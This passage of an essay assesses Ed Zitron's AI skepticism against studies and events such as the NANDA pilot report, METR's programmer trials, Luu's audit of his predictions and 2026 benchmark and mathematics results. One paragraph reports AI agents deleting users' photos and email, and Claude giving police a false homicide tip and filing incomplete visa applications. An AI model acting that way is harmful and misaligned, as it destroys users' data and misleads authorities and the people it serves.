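This number comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease et al., 2025), a report from NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops protocols for AI agents. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. In his August post on Where's Your Ed At, Zitron wrote that the report was "actually grimmer" than the press coverage, and called its list of five myths about AI in business probably the most wilting takedown he had seen.

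The data that come closest to supporting the 95% figure are in a chart of how far organizations got with general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and with tools that a company builds or buys for a particular task.

| Stage | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Challapally and colleagues don't make clear what these are percentages of. If they are shares of the same organizations, then 20% piloted a task-specific tool and 5% succeeded with one, so a quarter of those pilots worked, and most of the other 95% of organizations never ran one. About four in five pilots of general chatbots led to real use.

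*Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) makes much the same complaint. It quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor who had read the document several times and still couldn't work out where the 95% came from.

Another difficulty is that the study defines success in two ways. In the note under the chart, a task-specific tool counts as a success if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and the return is measured after six months. A tool that saved a little time would fail the first definition even though its return wasn't zero. Challapally and colleagues concede that six months may be too short, and that their figures come from interviews rather than company accounts.

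Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, pointed out that NANDA might want companies to believe that current AI fails and that agents using its protocols would fix the problem, though he saw no sign that this had skewed the results. He also cited two earlier surveys: Capgemini, a consulting firm, found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots. It's safe to say that many pilots failed, but the 95% figure isn't solid enough to use.

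Zitron and Kahn also disagreed about why the pilots failed. Kahn took the report to mean that the technology was fine and companies didn't know how to use it. Zitron called this a misreading and wrote, "This isn't something you learn your way out of." His reading was closer to the text. The "learning gap" that Challapally and colleagues describe is mostly in the tools, which don't retain feedback, adapt to a company's work or improve with use. When the researchers asked people what kept pilots from spreading, worries about the quality of the output came second, after unwillingness to adopt new tools.

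But Zitron's summary, that companies are trying to adopt generative AI and "it doesn't fucking work", leaves out what the same people thought of ChatGPT. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT, at $20 a month, because its drafts were better, even though the vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. She still wouldn't trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts, because it forgot her corrections and repeated its mistakes. Other users made a similar distinction between tasks. 70% preferred AI to a junior colleague for quick tasks such as emails and summaries, but 90% preferred a person for complex projects.

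That is a real limitation of the 2025 products, and Zitron can fairly criticize them for it. But it doesn't show that the models are useless, or that "AI isn't replacing anyone", as he also wrote. Challapally and colleagues found few layoffs overall, but at the companies furthest along with AI, executives put the cuts at 5–20% of customer support and administrative processing work.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

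Interviews and surveys rely on people's own impressions of AI, which can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomized trial with 16 programmers. They worked on large, established open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The typical project had over a million lines of code and strict standards for accepting changes.

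The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Then the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. Of 246 tasks, averaging two hours, 136 allowed AI and 110 didn't. When they could use AI, the developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. The measure was

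S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The developers predicted −24%. Afterwards they believed it had been −20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted −39% and −38%. The result was +19%, after an adjustment for the AI tasks having been slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. This fits a survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, cited by Dubach, in which 66% of developers named answers that were "almost right" as their top frustration with AI.

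Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might well speed up developers on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, because the programmers they studied had an advantage over the model from knowing their project so well. They added that better models or better prompting might reverse the result even in the same setting. Earlier experiments had found large gains. In one, developers writing a simple web server finished 56% faster with AI, but that is a self-contained exercise of a kind that models have seen many times in training.

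The gap between +19% and −20% may be more useful to Zitron's case than the slowdown itself. It is a good reason to discount any programmer's report of being faster with AI, including Willison's and Woolf's. It is weaker evidence against their claim that newer agents could complete projects that earlier ones couldn't, because that depends on whether the software works, not on how fast the work felt.

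### What changed in 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

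The estimate for the returning developers went from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size. But both new confidence intervals include zero, and METR called the data "only very weak evidence" of how much had changed.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30–50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so refusing meant giving up less money. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

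METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, because the study was missing the people who expected most from AI and the tasks where developers expected it to help most. That's reasonable but not certain, since developers in the first trial also expected AI to help, and it slowed them down. Developers may be reluctant to give up a tool because it saves time, or just because it makes the work more pleasant.

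METR also timed only the developers' work on their own tasks, including changes after review. It didn't count the time their reviewers spent or the cost of bugs that turned up later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual output was still up, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. A count of finished code therefore overstates the benefit, though the data doesn't prove a net loss, because a percentage rise in bugs can't simply be subtracted from a percentage rise in output.

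Faster coding can also help a company only so much. Dubach cites monitoring data in which the median developer wrote code for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. If AI made that coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, the developer would save only that 11%. Agents also help with reading, testing and debugging, so the possible saving is larger, but a large speedup on one task can still make little difference to the business.

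In spring 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper objected, in her essay *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* for The Argument, that Zitron can't dispute AI's usefulness to programmers with current data, so he cites "2024 and 2025 studies of much weaker AIs". She is right about the limits of such studies. METR's first trial and the NANDA research both ended in June 2025, before GPT-5 and the coding agents that impressed Woolf and Willison. They were fair evidence when Zitron wrote his August post, but they can't show what the tools of 2026 do.

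The kind of work and the programmer's knowledge of the project mattered at least as much as the age of the model. The 56% speedup on the web server came from a 2023 study, with an AI much weaker than the ones that slowed METR's developers in 2025.

Piper also says without qualification that AI makes programmers more productive in 2026, a stronger claim than METR was willing to make. Her examples include having Claude reproduce academic papers and work out which books in a set her school library lacked. These are good evidence that an agent can do useful work, but they don't measure how much time it saves. Zitron's complaint that nobody has proved large productivity gains is therefore stronger than his claim that the tools don't work.

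## The 2026 dispute over whether models had improved

Piper's complaint about old studies matters only if the tools had changed since those studies, and for much of 2026 Zitron denied that they had. In January he said models were "basically the same as they were a year ago" and had "the same efficacy", according to *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*.

### From "the same" to "more"

In March, Zitron wrote in *Why Are We Still Doing This?* that boosters could no longer use the future tense. He complained that people kept demanding proof of his claims about the present, then answered it with what AI would do next. He challenged anyone who believed capabilities were growing exponentially to tell him what had changed, without citing benchmarks. "Show me something that an LLM created, all on its own," he wrote, adding that it had to be great, and fast.

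In the same post, he made a large concession in passing, writing that "LLMs can write all code, but that doesn't mean the code is good". Seven months after writing that agents didn't work at all, he was worried that they worked well enough for engineers to stop reading what they produced. His example was Amazon, whose recent outages he blamed on its coding tool, Kiro. Amazon denied that AI was at fault, but the *Financial Times* reported that its junior and mid-level engineers now needed approval for AI-assisted changes.

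By April Zitron had returned to his broader claim. Piper's essay for The Argument quotes him complaining that nobody wants to discuss the fact that AI "isn't actually doing very much". He replied "What tasks, exactly? Who knows!" to people who said agents could carry out tasks with some oversight.

Zitron could be just as dismissive in conversation. A friend of Luu's gave up on a podcast in which the interviewer said models had improved a lot over the past year and Zitron answered, "Have they?" When Luu asked ChatGPT to find the episode from the friend's description, it found several interviews with much the same exchange. Zitron also rejects the comparison with the dot-com bubble, which left behind an internet that people kept using. In IT Brew's *‘Complete hogwash’*, he says the industry wants people to make that comparison so they will think of AI as "useful infrastructure".

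Luu notes that Zitron admitted to limited improvement in the middle of the year. Zitron's August 25 post, *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026), fits that description. He wrote that LLMs could do "more" than they used to and could be useful for speeding up small units of work. But he thought they had also become more dangerous because people now let them act on their files, and he linked to reports of agents deleting photos and email. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a report from The Verge that Anthropic's Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website.

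He also answered the charge that he never uses LLMs. He had recently spent half an hour getting one to debug his son's Minecraft add-on, and it had "sort of" worked. Another time, one installed a Pokémon mod for the game at his request, but it broke several things when he asked it to check that a PlayStation controller worked with the menus. He had also pasted in a crash log three or four times and got a useful answer. He asked whether this was supposed to impress him.

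Most people would find that underwhelming, and it reasonably explains why he wouldn't trust the software with anything important. Like his 2024 test of o1, though, it's limited evidence on whether models had improved, because he didn't give the same jobs to an older model. The mod is also a slightly awkward example for him, because the ChatGPT of early 2024 could have told him how to install it but couldn't have installed it on his computer.

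### Piper's charge that his reasons changed

Piper compares Zitron's "peak AI" post of March 2024 with one from April 2026 and finds that he reached the same conclusion with different arguments. She writes that in 2024 he argued that businesses weren't getting much from AI, that the products were expensive, and that AI companies would run out of money unless the technology got a lot better. She thinks this was a good argument at the time, since the companies were making a bet that could have failed. In her view they won it, because the models improved a great deal and the cost of GPT-4-level performance fell to about a thousandth of what it had been.

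Someone who argued that way in 2024 should have become less confident by 2026. Zitron instead relied more on accusations that OpenAI and Anthropic were misreporting revenue, though he admitted he had no proof in OpenAI's case. Piper calls this "radical skepticism", in which Zitron doubts every fact about the industry at once and so never works out which doubts are strongest. The blogger Nick Heer went further in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, arguing that Zitron's thinking is now closer to conspiracy theory.

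Her account of the shift is mostly right, but she overstates it when she says he can no longer make an economic case. His March post uses the word "con" a lot, but it is largely about economics, including what a subscription costs to serve and why customers might refuse to pay the full price. Fraud also has no bearing on whether the models improved, because a company can lie about its revenue and still have a much better product than it had two years before.

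Piper's other main criticism is of Zitron's method: she tests agents regularly and says it isn't clear to her that he does, although he writes hundreds of thousands of words about what they can and can't do. She answers his "Who knows!" with her own list of uses, which includes working out which soccer club practices at her local recreation center and designing robot-themed handwriting exercises for a kindergartner. These are small jobs, but thousands of people could have given him a similar list, and she thinks a journalist who covers AI has a duty to ask them. His Minecraft experiments, published four months later, only partly address this criticism, because he was mostly checking that he hadn't missed something.

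### Luu's audit of the predictions

Luu started from a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's record. The post came from a forum for people who want AI to go faster, and Luu couldn't tell whether its author had chosen the predictions fairly, so he checked for himself. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He threw out entries where he thought ChatGPT had misread Zitron, most of which would have counted against Zitron.

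Luu also left out predictions that nobody could yet check or that could hardly fail. The Reddit post had scored Zitron as wrong for saying OpenAI would collapse within two years. Luu found that Zitron had actually said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu didn't give Zitron credit for this prediction, since a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

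The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, makes the reason clear. It is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster who gives 99.9% to something that fails to happen gets 0.998, which is terrible. If the same forecaster adds 99 near-certainties at 99.9% and all of them come true, the average drops to about 0.01. Zitron doesn't attach probabilities to his predictions, so Luu had to infer his confidence from the wording. When Google set a target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot, for example, Zitron called the number so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired. Gemini reached 750 million.

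In two of the failed predictions, both from 2024, Zitron said that hallucinations and the shortage of training data would keep models from getting much better. Luu marks both wrong, along with the reasoning behind them. The business predictions that Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*, quotes from the audit were also wrong. Zitron thought $10 billion was an implausibly high price for the company behind Cursor, which sold for $60 billion, and he expected the AI bubble to pop by the second quarter of 2026.

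Luu didn't score statements about the present, but he points out that Zitron's "trapped in amber" line from December 2024 and his "same efficacy" line from January 2026 together imply almost no progress since late 2023. Luu acknowledges the objection that people say "nothing has changed" when they mean "not much", and that small changes can accumulate. He doesn't think this is enough to defend a series of such claims covering less than three years.

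The audit has weaknesses, and Luu acknowledges most of them. He wrote it after four hours of sleep, says it almost certainly contains several errors, and corrected one entry after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably meant GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. He found so many mistakes in Zitron's posts that he worried about becoming careless with them. He holds index funds and some start-up investments but doesn't work for an AI company. The larger problem is that nobody knows how ChatGPT chose the predictions. It may well have favored the famous ones, so the audit can't be used to estimate what share of all Zitron's predictions were wrong. But Zitron's 2024 argument rested on the two predictions about capability, so any fair sample would include them.

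*How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026) describes a *Vanity Fair* interview that included a single question about Zitron's wrong predictions since 2024. According to Heer, Zitron brushed it off by saying he had learned a lot in those two years. Heer notes that Luu found errors as late as November 2025, and that most of Zitron's predictions after that were too vague to check or hadn't come due. In the same interview, Zitron guessed that LLMs were really a $30-billion-a-year industry. That is far below what investors were hoping for, but that much annual spending suggests that customers find LLMs useful.

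### How much models changed

Piper is a journalist and Luu is a programmer, so they are better placed to check what Zitron wrote than to measure what models can do. The nonprofit ARC Prize publishes tests meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so the solver has to discover the goal as well as reach it.

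In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the benchmark. In November 2026, ARC Prize gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 95.8% on the same test. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. By November, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The difference shows how much the software around a model can affect its score, so the 70.3% is the fairer figure for comparing models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

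Zitron's January claim of "the same efficacy" was wrong when he made it, because METR's 50% time horizon had more than doubled between o3, in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November. The ARC-AGI-3 scores from November 2026 can't disprove that claim, since Astra didn't exist in January, but they do bear on his side remark in August that another year of progress would probably bring "the same thing, I guess?" Less than three months after that remark, models could handle most of a test on which they had scored almost nothing in March.

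Zitron banned benchmarks because developers train models specifically to solve them. His example was SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects, which he said the industry had to stop using for that reason. Such training is a serious problem for any test whose answers are on the web. It's less serious for ARC-AGI-2, because ARC Prize doesn't publish the puzzles it uses for official scores, though developers can still practice on similar ones. The problem doesn't apply to unsolved mathematical problems, which have no known answer to memorize.

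### Open problems and practical use

In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the central assumptions of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem that asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but the hypothesis held that no method could get below

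2^(δn)

for some fixed number δ greater than zero. If that were true, then however good the algorithm, adding a certain fixed number of variables would always double the worst-case work. The new algorithm takes 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. As the problem gets bigger, it takes more and more extra variables to double the work.

OpenAI published its refutation with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's own algorithm with no human input. Few results could better match Zitron's demand in March for something great that an LLM had created "all on its own".

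On October 6, OpenAI had also released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. By the time they wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which they call normal for research mathematics.

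The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced nothing publishable on roughly nine in ten. In most jobs, that failure rate would support Zitron's view that LLMs are too unreliable to depend on. It matters less in mathematics, because a Lean proof either passes the check or doesn't, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost about as much, each full solution cost roughly $1,700 to $17,000. Zitron had also asked for fast results, and each one took the equivalent of about three hours on ChatGPT's most expensive plan.

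Zitron falls back on the claim that none of this is useful. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson partly agrees, saying he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and is among the most widely used calculations in engineering. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n data points, and the new one takes n(log n)^0.9999999999999. Taken at face value, that saves less than a trillionth of the steps on a billion data points.

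Aaronson still thinks that people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful. He has no doubt that if mathematicians absorbed the ideas in all these papers, they would find new uses for them, some of them practical. Zitron's rule against the future tense rules out that answer. The rule is reasonable for a company selling subscriptions, but it would also have ruled out most of the pure mathematics that engineers now rely on.

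Zitron's January claim of "the same efficacy" was about what models can do, though, not how useful they are. A result with no commercial value can still refute it, because a model that settles a famous problem has an ability its predecessors lacked.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized LLMs for years, made a better objection the day after OpenAI's October 6 release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had said almost nothing about how the system worked. He wrote that it might be a real step toward general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". Leech and colleagues later supplied the failure rate he had asked for, but OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Marcus's doubt fits METR's finding that agents do much worse on work that calls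 for judgment. Here Marcus, unlike Zitron, accepts that the systems improved and questions how far the improvement extends.

### The best case for Zitron

Zitron's defenders have a stronger case about adoption than about capability. Piper cites the number of large companies that pay for AI as a sign that it's useful. But in his March post Zitron describes engineers made to use LLMs by bosses who don't understand the tools or the work, and Tsai quotes a commenter who says managers often just want to call their company "AI-first". If managers order people to use a tool, its usage figures are weak evidence that it helps. Such orders can't explain all the demand, since plenty of people pay for AI themselves, and many of the programmers METR tried to recruit refused to work without it.

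The tools can also improve much more than the results companies get from them. In October, AI Forecast Ledger relayed an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. That agrees with the figures on growing review times and makes Zitron's question about what faster coding is for more precise.

Executives oversell AI, as Piper herself says. Zitron's example is the payments company Block, which cut 4,000 jobs while its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, talked about a new way of working with AI. Block's workforce had grown two and a half times over between 2019 and 2025. Zitron thinks the company had hired too many people and that AI was a less embarrassing explanation. He doesn't prove this, but an announcement like Dorsey's isn't evidence that AI did the work of 4,000 people either.

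His defenders' best point is that a product can be worth its price to customers and still not justify what it cost to build. Piper pays $100 a month for Claude and says it is worth comfortably more than that to her. Zitron would answer that the price is artificially low. He calculates that a customer on the $20 plan can use up to $163 of computing a month, which might cost Anthropic about $101 to provide. The average customer uses less, and Piper compares those who use the most to the hungriest guests at an all-you-can-eat restaurant. But she accepts the general point. She puts the annual pay of American software workers at around $250 billion and thinks that coding alone probably couldn't justify all the planned data centers if AI stopped improving.

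The argument about money still depends partly on the argument about progress. The commenter quoted by Tsai expects heavy users to switch to cheaper models that anyone can download, leaving OpenAI and Anthropic unable to earn what they need. TechCrunch's October report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections is at least consistent with that. But customers will switch only if the cheaper models have become good enough. If the commenter is right, Zitron could be right about the companies for a reason that contradicts his claims about the technology.
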